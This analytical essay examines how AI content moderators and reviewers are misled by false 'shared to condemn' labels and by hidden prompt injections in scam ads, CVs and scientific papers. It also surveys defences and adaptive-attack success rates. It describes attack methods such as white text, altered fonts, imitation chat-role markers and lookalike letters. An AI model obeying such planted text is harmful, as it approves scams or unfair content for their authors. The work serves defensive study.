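If b is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The team then scores minor bugs at 0.15 and serious ones at 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A reporter whose bug has a severity of 0.3 would like a score of 0.4, which is halfway between those scores, so he has no reason to prefer either label. Anyone with a less severe bug is better off calling it minor. A scale with more labels would fail because reporters would exaggerate by a step. Once b reaches 0.25, even two labels fail, and the team learns nothing from the report's rating.

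People who want a moderator to allow a post often have a stronger motive to lie than this reporter, because they want the same verdict whatever the truth is. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate this with Sally, a job applicant. If she would be miserable in a demanding job without the ability for it, the employer can ask whether she has the ability, because she has no reason to lie. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, the employer learns nothing from her claim to have the ability. A scammer is like Sally in the second case, because he wants his ad allowed even when that is the wrong decision.

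Even such a sender can provide information if asked a question he has no reason to answer falsely. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants the buyer to take either one. The seller can credibly say which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, if a researcher only wants a security team to take up one of two bug reports and doesn't care which, the team could learn more by asking him to rank them than by asking how serious each one is. Wolitzky questions how robust these equilibria are, because a slight preference for one product could make the seller's answer unreliable.

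Real people also lie less than the theory predicts, as Farrell and Rabin acknowledge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* is one of several papers that include a penalty for lying in the model. A claim that takes no effort to make can therefore be good evidence for a while. An invented example shows how it stops being good evidence.

Out of 1,000 posts that repeat a hateful slogan, 600 condemn it and 400 endorse it. Half of the people who condemn it add the label "shared to condemn", but at first only 1% of those who endorse it do. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a labelled post really condemns the slogan:

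odds with the label = odds without it × P(label if condemning) / P(label if endorsing)

This comes to 600/400 × 0.50/0.01, or 75 to 1. The label appears on 300 honest posts and 4 dishonest ones, so the label is correct 98.7% of the time. A moderator that allows a post when it is at least 90% sure would allow all 304, and few people would complain.

Then the endorsers notice, and half of them start using the label too. The ratio on the right becomes 0.50/0.50, and the odds return to 600/400. A labelled post now has a 60% chance of being honest, the same as if the moderator had ignored the label. If the moderator keeps accepting the label, it allows 200 posts that endorse the slogan. If it updates its estimate, no labelled post reaches 90%, and 300 honest people lose an exception that the rules give them.

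If every endorser adopted the label, the chance would fall to 43% and the label would count slightly against a post. Endorsers would then do better to leave it off, and as they did, it would move back towards being no evidence either way. Using the label takes no technical skill, because it is only three words to copy.

### Detecting a lie without the context

Companies often put a filter in front of a model to catch malicious text. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), such filters usually miss the more developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the methods con artists use on people. One example is a 2025 email that reads like an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring and states that the recipient's AI assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had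 asked ChatGPT to research a related subject in the day's emails.

OpenAI argues that detecting such an attack with a filter becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. The example email contains requests that a filter can look for. A false claim that a post was "shared to condemn" gives a filter less to look for, because an honest user would write the same words. OpenAI therefore puts much of its effort into limiting what a deceived agent can do, but those limits do little to correct a moderator's wrong verdict.

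The missing context is sometimes easy to supply, though. OpenAI mentions a customer who tells a support agent that a refund never went through. A model that reads only the message can judge whether the customer sounds sincere, but a practised liar can sound sincere too. The company's payment records may quickly show whether the refund went through.

### Claims that someone can check

Claims that the receiver can check work differently from cheap talk. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows the number and can stay silent or be vague, but he can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later and hold him to what he said. If he promises "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised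 seven. If he promises nothing, the buyer should expect an empty box. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Grossman adds that buyers would treat any claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached much the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but not misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman discloses everything relevant.

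This suggests that a moderator should give a checkable claim no credit until someone has checked it. If an advertiser claims an exemption, for example, the moderator looks for it in the platform's own list. If the exemption isn't listed, the moderator treats the ad as if the claim were absent.

The rule is harsher than it looks, because the theory assumes that honest people can prove what they say. An anonymous witness who posts a video of police violence may be unable to prove who she is without endangering herself, and a moderator that assumed the worst would silence her. Milgrom's theory also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom also analyses a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then picks the most favourable ones, as a job applicant picks referees, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no more favourable.

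Several kinds of evidence can replace a self-description, such as the sender authentication already used in email. Under DKIM, a widely used standard, the sending domain adds a digital signature, and the recipient's mail system checks it against a key that the domain publishes. If a bank signs all its mail, a missing or invalid signature is a strong reason to doubt that a message came from its fraud team. But a valid signature shows only that a domain takes responsibility for the email. A criminal can sign mail from a lookalike domain he registered, or send it from an employee's stolen account.

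Signed provenance does something similar for images. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record of where a file came from and how someone changed it, which makes later tampering detectable. The record doesn't show whether the photographer staged the scene or whether the caption is true. A missing record proves little, since many devices never create one and some services remove it.

Account history is less exact than a label but harder to copy. In the example of the 1,000 posts, suppose that 40% of the people who condemn the slogan have a long record of opposing racism, compared with 4% of those who endorse it. The odds that an account with such a record is condemning the slogan are 600/400 × 0.40/0.04, or 15 to 1. That is a probability of about 94%, enough for the moderator to allow the post. It would allow 240 honest posts and 16 dishonest ones, but the other 360 honest posters,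 including everyone who joined last week, would get no benefit. Attackers can also buy or steal old accounts, and as they do, the ratio falls as it did for the label, though more slowly and at some expense.

Outside records are the best evidence where they exist. A clinic can check the claim "the patient is stable" against monitor readings, although the last reading may be hours old. Without readings, the triage system has only the message, and treating every such message as an emergency would fill the queue.

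Grossman also considers qualities that nobody can verify directly, such as how well a manufacturer has built a car. The manufacturer can still offer a warranty against breakdowns, which are easy to observe. A platform could similarly take a deposit from advertisers and keep it if customers later prove fraud. This makes lying expensive without requiring the moderator to detect it, but it works only if some later event reveals the truth. Fraud tends to be revealed when customers complain, but a false claim of satire may never be exposed.

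None of this evidence establishes intent. A reporter with a verified account can post a genuine photograph and add a slur out of contempt. A reclaimed slur is even harder to judge, because the exception may depend on who the speaker is and what he means by the word. Proving that he belongs to the group would require intrusive checks and would still not establish what he meant. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no one can easily verify because "best" is too vague. A speaker's claim that he used a slur ironically is at least as hard to check.

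Platforms can avoid part of the problem by judging what a post conveys to its audience instead of what its author privately meant. Meta partly does this by requiring that the intention be clear. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* goes further by requiring that the educational or artistic context "must appear in the images or audio of the video itself", not just in the title or description. Someone who wants to pass off a hateful speech as a documentary then has to put the context where viewers will see or hear it, and a convincing rebuttal would undermine his propaganda. A disclaimer undermines it much less if his followers know that he doesn't mean it, and to catch him, a moderator has to detect that the disclaimer is insincere.

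## Text that the moderator reads and people do not see

A disclaimer may weaken a propagandist's message if his followers see it, but not if only the moderator reads it. He can show it to the moderator alone whenever the text that the moderator receives differs from the text that a page or file displays.

### Two texts in one page

A web page's source code contains both the words and the rules for displaying them. The rules can shrink a paragraph to zero size or keep it off the screen. A program that extracts the words and ignores the rules will pass that paragraph to the model with everything else. Unit 42 also found instructions in parts of the code that browsers don't normally display, and in text that a script added after the page had loaded.

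A PDF can hide text just as easily. Extraction usually discards the colour and size of letters, so the model receives white text on a white background as ordinary sentences. A subtler method alters the font, which links each character's code to the shape that appears on the page. Someone can change those links so that a reader sees a copyright notice while the codes spell an instruction. Li, Xiong and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, 2026) used this method to test AI reviewers of scientific papers.

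Hiding the text helps the attacker because most items also have a human audience. Customers would distrust an ad that openly ordered its reviewer to approve it, and a recruiter might throw out a CV that did the same. Hidden text also makes a wrong verdict harder to investigate, because a person looking at the page sees nothing that could explain it.

### What people see and the machine misses

People can also see messages that the moderator may miss. In a June 2026 study of disguised text, Yang and colleagues scattered the words of short harmful messages through glowing reviews of hotels, films and products, and emphasised those words. Readers connect the emphasised words, but the moderator receives one long sequence in which pleasant words far outnumber harmful ones, often with no trace of the emphasis.

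First, 120 participants compared the legibility of 108 designs. Another 250 then tried to identify the harmful words in the best 21, and 92% succeeded with the most legible design. A single submission in that design cut GPT-4o's detection rate for hateful messages from 98.5% to 4.4%, and that of Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety from 86.8% to 11.8%. Participants knew that they were looking for harmful language, so people scrolling through a feed might notice less. In control surveys with only harmless text, participants raised a false alarm about 3% of the time, so they weren't simply calling everything harmful.

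Mixing the message into a review evaded Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, about 70% of the time. Adding the strongest emphasis raised the evasion rate to 99%.

### An ad addressed to its reviewer

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained hidden text for an AI ad reviewer. The text claimed to replace the reviewer's old instructions, stated that a compliance team had already validated the ad, and repeated the word "approved" many times. It combined a command with a false claim about the ad, much like the note in the herbal tea example.

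Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success, though many reports say that the ad got through, perhaps because Unit 42 called the case a "bypass" in its heading. The page is therefore good evidence only that a scammer expected an AI reviewer and tried to influence it.

### White text in CVs

Job applicants have tried something similar. In September 2025, Akdemir and Levy, who work at the large job site Indeed, published examples from real CVs in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*. In every case they identified, the applicant had used very small white text, often to repeat a phrase that was circulating online as a way to trick the hiring system.

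They then tested such text on a model that labels how well a CV meets each of an employer's criteria, from 0 (no evidence) to 4. Their data covered 1,564 job-applicant pairs, with about ten criteria per pair. Before any attack, the model gave a 0 in 34.3% of cases. The researchers inserted one of ten texts into the CVs and counted the attack as successful if the share of zeros fell significantly. Some texts were plain commands, while others claimed that the chief executive had personally vetted the candidate, or that a children's charity would close if the candidate didn't get the job.

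The researchers ran 1,200 experiments across five OpenAI models and 24 combinations of prompts and defences. The reasoning model o4-mini resisted all ten texts without any special defence. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini also resisted them once the researchers added explicit warnings and a measure designed for this problem. They describe this as 100% robustness, but their test measures the share of zeros across the whole collection, so a few applicants could still have gained. The researchers also put the text directly into the CV's extracted content, so they tested only what happens after concealment has succeeded.

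One of the warnings was that the candidate was definitely trying to manipulate the model. Akdemir and Levy expected this to cause trouble on honest CVs. It made no difference to most models, although o4-mini sometimes refused to answer.

### Notes to scientific reviewers

In June 2025, several papers on arXiv, a public archive of research, were found to contain hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for praise. Conferences and journals rely on other researchers to review submissions, and Li and colleagues cite a survey in *Nature* in which more than half of researchers said they use AI tools for this, often against the rules. A chatbot that scores a submission is acting as a moderator, whether or not the conference knows.

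These real instructions seem to have achieved little. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tried five of them on GPT-4o and found no measurable effect. There was not much room for one, because GPT-4o gave about 8 out of 10 to papers that ICLR, a leading AI conference, had rejected. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which reports another test with hidden white text, also found that unaltered rejected papers scored above the borderline for acceptance. (One of its AI reviewers usually cut papers off before the conclusion, where the hidden text was, so the researchers had to feed the text in separately.)

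Hidden text that Collu and colleagues designed worked much better. On 26 rejected papers, it raised the average score GPT-4o gave from 7.93 to 9.79. In smaller tests on two papers, scores from the reasoning model o3 rose from 6.40 to 9.39, and those from Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 7.23 to 8.19. The text imitated the markers that separate speakers in a chat. In a related test, hidden text told GPT-4o to slip telltale letters into its review. GPT-4o did so at least 90% of the time with the imitation markers and at most 5% of the time without them. This fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues later measured.

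Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, gave GPT-5-mini 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large AI conference. A hidden request for a positive review raised the model's average score by only 0.35 points, from 6.86 to 7.21. Even without the request, its average was 1.16 points above the human average of 5.70. But when the hidden text asked specifically for the top score, GPT-5-mini gave it in 30% of cases, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so in nearly 57%.

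GPT-5-mini did better in *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 kinds of attack on 13 models. The open models reviewed 200 papers and blank conference templates, and the closed models reviewed 50. The most effective attack flipped 86% of decisions by the open model Mistral Small. None of the 15 increased the number of papers that GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini accepted. Each model had to score seven criteria separately and justify each score, which may be harder to override than a single overall rating.

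In the most recent of these comparisons, Li and colleagues put one hidden request for praise into 898 papers and tested 12 models. The table gives the share of papers that rose to at least 8 out of 10, among those the same model had scored below 8 without the attack.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
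| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, largely resisted hidden text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out two months later and did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a newer model isn't necessarily more resistant.

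The percentages exaggerate the practical difference, though. Gemini 3 Flash gave about 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers at least 8 before any attack, so the 62.6% is a share of the remaining 13%, or about 8% of all the papers. GPT-5.4 scored 96% of the papers below 8, so the attack had to raise its scores much further. GPT-5.4 was also tested with only one instruction, which was blunt and widely publicised. GPT-5-mini's results in the study by Zhu and colleagues suggest that a more specific request could work better.

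### How conferences responded

According to Collu and colleagues, in 2025 NeurIPS and the computer vision conference CVPR prohibited reviewers from submitting papers to any language model, while ICLR and AAAI used models in their own review processes. Li and colleagues report that for 2026, ICLR classified hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. ICML, another major AI conference, introduced a framework that lets reviewers use models that meet its privacy requirements.

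A misconduct rule may work quite well on researchers, who submit under their own names and have careers to lose, but it would do little against a scammer with a disposable account.

It may also catch people with better motives. Collu and colleagues point out that an author might hide an instruction solely to expose a reviewer who is secretly using a chatbot, and they consider this ethical. They suggest organisers could plant such text themselves.

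### Reviewing only what a person would see

Concealment needs two versions of an item, so a platform can remove it by discarding the version that people don't see. The moderator opens the page as a browser would, takes a picture of it and reads the picture. If r(x) is the picture of item x, the verdict becomes

V(p, x) = W(p, r(x))

where W is the model that reads the picture. Two items with identical pictures then get the same verdict, apart from any randomness in the model, however much their code differs. This is a guarantee, and it holds even if W is easy to fool. It also defeats altered fonts, because the picture contains the copyright notice and not the codes underneath.

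The guarantee covers only text that leaves no trace in the picture. Collu and colleagues warn that an attacker could get past a filter for white text by using a very faint colour. Faint letters may also be a problem in a picture if the model can read what a person would overlook.

It may also take several pictures to capture a page. On the scam page that Unit 42 found, the "Buy Now" button appeared only after a visitor clicked on the discount, so a single picture would not have shown it. A dishonest site can even send one page to the reviewer and another to customers.

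Software that recognises text in images makes mistakes, and Collu and colleagues note that passing on only the recognised text loses figures and formatting that matter in a scientific paper. A model that reads images directly could keep the figures and formatting, but it would also read any instructions in the images. In the notice on its page, Unit 42 asks AI agents not to extract text from the page's images, some of which show real attacks.

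Using a different extraction program is cheaper but may not help. Collu and colleagues uploaded their altered papers to ChatPDF, a service that extracts text with its own software before sending it to OpenAI's models. The hidden text still worked in nearly every trial.

A platform can instead keep both versions and compare them. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, describes a method from earlier research that treats any mismatch as a sign of hidden content and passes that content to a detector. The detector is necessary because plenty of hidden text is innocent, such as image descriptions for blind readers or the searchable text behind a scanned page. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 ads hide instructions, and 2% of the others hide text for ordinary reasons. A perfect comparison would flag about 2,010 ads, with roughly 200 honest ones for every attack.

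Attackers can also hide an instruction by replacing its letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, so that a search for suspicious phrases misses it. When Collu and colleagues disguised an instruction this way, GPT-4o still followed it 79% of the time, compared with 93% without the disguise. Normalising the text, by converting lookalikes to a standard form and removing invisible characters, makes the search work again, but a careless rule would also damage legitimate text in Russian or Greek.

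Normalisation can make the reverse problem worse. If a platform strips the formatting only from the moderator's copy, readers still see the emphasised message, but the moderator loses its best clue to it. Stripping the formatting from the published post as well is safer, though Yang and colleagues found that about 80% of people could still read a version that relied on capital letters alone. Giving the moderator a picture of the post should help more, but Yang and colleagues tested only moderators that read text.

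Even if rendering removed all the text that people can't see, attackers could still make false claims in the visible text. *When AI reviews science* (2026) lists stacked praise and misleading conclusions among the ways to influence an AI reviewer, and both can appear in a paper's main text. Some attackers lose very little by writing openly. A CV can visibly call its owner exceptionally qualified, because recruiters expect applicants to praise themselves. Rendering would remove the note to the ad reviewer from the scam ad for military glasses, but the fake discount and invented comments would remain, since the scammer wrote those for people to see.

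## Training models to resist, and how often attacks still succeed

An AI moderator has to read whatever the public will read, so some hostile text will always reach it. Developers therefore try to make the model itself harder to influence by changing its prompt, its training or the way it represents the content it reviews. Most of this work targets instructions in that content and does little about false claims.

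### Marking the item and repeating the task

The methods that take the least work change only the prompt. In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed Spotlighting, a set of ways to show a model which text is untrusted. The simplest puts a marker at each end of the item and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can type the closing one and then add instructions that appear to be outside the item, so the software should pick new markers at random for every item.

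Another version marks the item throughout, for instance by replacing every space with an unusual character, so the model doesn't need to keep track of where the item began. Spotlighting can also encode the whole item so that it no longer looks like ordinary language. A strong model can decode and read it, but a weaker one makes mistakes, which is a real problem for a moderator that has to notice sarcasm.

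Prompt sandwiching repeats the task after the untrusted text. A moderator would receive the policy, then the item, then a reminder to judge the item under the policy. The model computes its verdict at the end of the sequence, so it helps if the last words come from the platform rather than the poster.

The markers and the reminder add text to the model's input without changing the model, so they help only as far as the model already tends to follow the developer's instructions.

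### Training on planted instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to rank the system message above the user message, and the user message above text that tools fetch. Developers build training examples in which a lower-ranked text contains an instruction. If that instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the correct answer is the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. If the instruction is compatible, such as a user's request for a reply in Spanish, the correct answer follows it. Without the compatible examples, the model could learn to ignore its users altogether.

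StruQ (Chen et al., 2024) uses software outside the model to put the developer's instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt. Reserved markers divide the parts, and the software deletes anything in the data that imitates a marker. The researchers then trained the model on examples in which the data contained an extra instruction and the answer ignored it.

Its successor, SecAlign, also shows the model what to avoid. Each training example has a good answer, which does the developer's task, and a bad answer, which obeys the planted instruction. Training increases the margin

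m = log[P(good) / P₀(good)] − log[P(bad) / P₀(bad)]

where P₀ is the probability that the model gave an answer before this training and P is the probability it gives now. Suppose a model is reviewing a scam ad with a planted request, and it starts at 60% for "block" and 40% for "allow". If training takes it to 90% and 10%, the margin rises from 0 to log(1.5) − log(0.25), or about 1.8. The training pushes hardest on examples where the margin is still small.

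SecAlign's published training used general tasks, not moderation verdicts. A platform could build its own pairs of verdicts, but it would have to include honest items that address the reviewer. If every ad in the training data with a note to the moderator were a scam, the model might learn to block anything containing such a note, including Unit 42's article.

### Giving data its own embeddings

Before its first layer, a language model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it. The word "approve" normally has the same embedding in a policy and in a post, so the model has to infer from the surrounding tokens which one the word came from.

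ASIDE, a design that Zverev and others published in 2025, gives the same word one embedding in the moderator's policy and another in the post under review. Software labels every token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of the data tokens by 90 degrees. It turns each pair of numbers (a, b) in the embedding into (−b, a), so a pair that is (3, 1) in the policy becomes (−1, 3) in the post. The two embeddings are at right angles however the poster words the text. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs further training to use it. ASIDE models separated instructions from data better than models with the same training and no rotation.

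An attacker can copy the style of a system message, which the role probes showed can matter more than the tags, but he can't undo the rotation, because the software applies it to every token he writes. The model still learns from examples what to do with rotated words, so the design guarantees that his text is labelled but doesn't guarantee how the model responds to it. The design also requires changing the model's internals, which a platform that rents a closed model can't do.

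### Twelve defences under attack

Researchers usually tested such defences on fixed collections of attacks, and the defences looked very effective. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. They picked the attack most likely to break each defence and tuned it to that defence.

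The attacks fell into four families. Gradient attacks use a model's internals to calculate which changes of wording make the wanted output more likely. In reinforcement-learning attacks, a second language model writes attempts and is trained on their scores to write better ones. Search attacks keep a pool of attempts and have a language model rewrite the promising ones. Human attacks came from an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

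Against agents with Spotlighting or sandwiching, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human competitors found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One attack that beat sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's task is no help there, since the agent is already trying to do it. (Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting as marking the trusted text, the reverse of the original design, so the result may not hold for every version.)

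Training did no better than prompting. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign, a later form of SecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time in the fixed test and 96% of the time when attackers used search. In every test case against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attack made the model produce a set phrase instead of doing its task. Most of these attacks on trained models imitated system-level instructions. Deleting forged markers doesn't prevent that, because an imitation can be convincing without them.

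The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses. Six were detectors, and even the most resistant, PIGuard, failed in 71% of cases. Two others were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, and the attacks beat both at least 96% of the time.

One experiment came fairly close to moderation. The model had to label the sentiment of a text, and the attacker had to make it detect spam instead. The successful attack described sentiment as a secondary clue for deciding what was spam, without ever telling the model to abandon its task. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence. Someone could attack a content policy the same way, with a post that claims to explain what the policy's terms mean.

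The figures of 95% and 96% are the shares of test cases that fell to an attack optimised against them, not the chance that any one message works. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether anyone could break a defence, not what it would cost. Their results refute the near-zero attack success rates that developers had reported as measures of robustness. They don't show whether a defence might still be good enough in the economic sense, against a scammer with $5 to spend on each attempt.

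### More training attacks, weaker defence

Nasr and colleagues conclude from earlier work on image recognition that training a model on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. The only training that has produced meaningful robustness keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns, and even that protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

The choice of those attacks matters a good deal. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment from November in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH universities ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

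The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen ones that simple attacks could already break. But the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

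Part of their explanation is that attack tools tend to reuse whatever works. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer met the requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick learns to resist that trick. This also makes a vendor's claim to have blocked thousands of attacks hard to interpret, because outsiders don't know how many different attacks there were.

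PIPETTE is a system that sorts attacks by technique and rewards a tool for finding new ones. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves what the user asked for. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their attempts about 250 times broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (64.95% against 61.86%), so its resistance did not come from refusing to work.

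Checking whether each action serves the user's request suits an agent better than a moderator. Uploading a password file clearly doesn't help summarise a page, so the check can catch it. But when a moderator is asked for a verdict on an ad, recording the ad as allowed serves the request even if the verdict is wrong, so the check can miss the manipulation.

### Rates from the companies' own tests

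AI companies publish a system card with each major model, reporting tests of its abilities and risks. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 was unusual in giving separate injection results for each setting, such as coding and web browsing. The card for its successor, Claude Opus 5, does the same and also compares the model with competitors.

The comparison uses a benchmark that Gray Swan, a security company, built with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers. People competed to hijack leading models in 28 scenarios, and the benchmark contains 1,130 of their attacks that worked well across models. An attack succeeds if it causes serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment.

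A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the other two GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some, so the test doesn't favour Claude in that respect. The comparison leaves out GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Mythos 5.2.

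These are still fixed attacks, and the people who wrote them were not trying to break Opus 5. Anthropic warns, citing Nasr and colleagues, that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, and it reports three further tests with stronger attackers. For coding and computer use (operating programs through the screen), it used Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, with 200 attempts per scenario. For web browsing, it used attacks by professional testers on 129 web environments the models had not seen in training, with 10 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the model's extended reasoning on, first for the model alone and then with safeguards.

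| Model | Coding, alone | Coding, safeguards | Computer use, alone | Computer use, safeguards | Browser, alone | Browser, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 3.70% | 0% |

Opus 5 resists attacks much better than Opus 4.8 in every setting. In coding, however, Gray Swan trained Shade against older models before using it to attack the new ones, so an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

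The safeguards in the first two settings are probes that inspect what tools return and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In the browser, Anthropic adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and calls the combination auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the zero result depends on auto mode, and that Opus 5 alone did worse than Sonnet 5.

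The zero is also uncertain because it comes from only 1,290 attempts. If those attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.23%, or 2,300 in a million, could still have produced no successes. Ten attempts at the same page are not independent, so the true rate could be higher.

These protections would help a moderator less. Blocking dangerous actions doesn't prevent a wrong verdict, because "allow" is an ordinary output. The probes might help more, but they inspect what tools return, so a platform that puts each post in the user message could accidentally bypass them.

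### Fifteen tries, or a million

If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.998^15 of the time, or 3.0%. The measured rate for Opus 5 was lower, at 2.0%. Other results also fall below the rate independence would predict, often by more, including older tests of Claude Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and of Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, from VentureBeat.

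| Model | One try | Number of tries | Rate if tries were independent | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

(The rows come from different tests, so they don't show how much Claude improved between versions. With safeguards, the last figure was 57.1%.)

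The measured rates are lower because some situations are much harder to attack than others, and trying again in a hard one gains an attacker little. Suppose a model resists every attack in 96% of situations, and one attempt in 20 works in the other 4%. The average success rate is then 0.2% for one try and 4% × (1 − 0.95^15), or 2.1%, for 15 tries. These are almost exactly the published figures for Opus 5.

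But an attacker who can choose his situation will look for one of the 4%. In the computer-use test, Opus 5 failed in only one of the 14 scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successful attacks came from the 200 attempts on that scenario, so the attacker's chance there was about 7.5% per attempt, compared with an average of 0.54% across all scenarios. An advertiser who discovers that a moderator handles one kind of ad badly will presumably submit more ads of that kind.

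Anthropic says its tests favor the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the exact situation they face, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is less reassuring for a platform that publishes its rules and returns a verdict on every ad within seconds.

Volume matters even if each sender gets only one try. If a moderator received a million hostile items a day and 0.2% of them worked, it would let 2,000 through. If a million senders could each try 15 times and 2.0% of the senders succeeded, 20,000 senders would get something through.

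### Where newer models do worse

Newer models aren't always safer. Opus 5 came out after Sonnet 5, but when neither had safeguards, attackers hijacked Opus 5 nearly twice as often in coding and about four times as often in the browser. Mythos 5 resisted almost every attack in coding but failed 29.7% of the time in the browser. Extended reasoning didn't always help either. Without it, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 17.44% of the time in coding and 17.8% of the time in the browser. With it, the rate fell in coding but rose in the browser.

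Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did as well or better on every injection test in the card, but also warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, a weakness that matters particularly for moderators. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the problem lies in text that people paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, covers the same problem and tells developers to mark pasted text in user messages.

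A moderator model that receives each post inside a user message is in much the same position as an assistant whose user pastes in an email and asks about it. Improved resistance to attacks in web pages and tool results may not help it at all. The recommended remedy is a form of marking the untrusted text, which adaptive attackers have beaten before.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seems to have the opposite weakness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures when the attack came directly through the chat, and more when it came through tools and outside content. So a developer can't assume that the tool role is the safer place for an item on every model. Testing both placements, and retesting after each upgrade, is easy enough.

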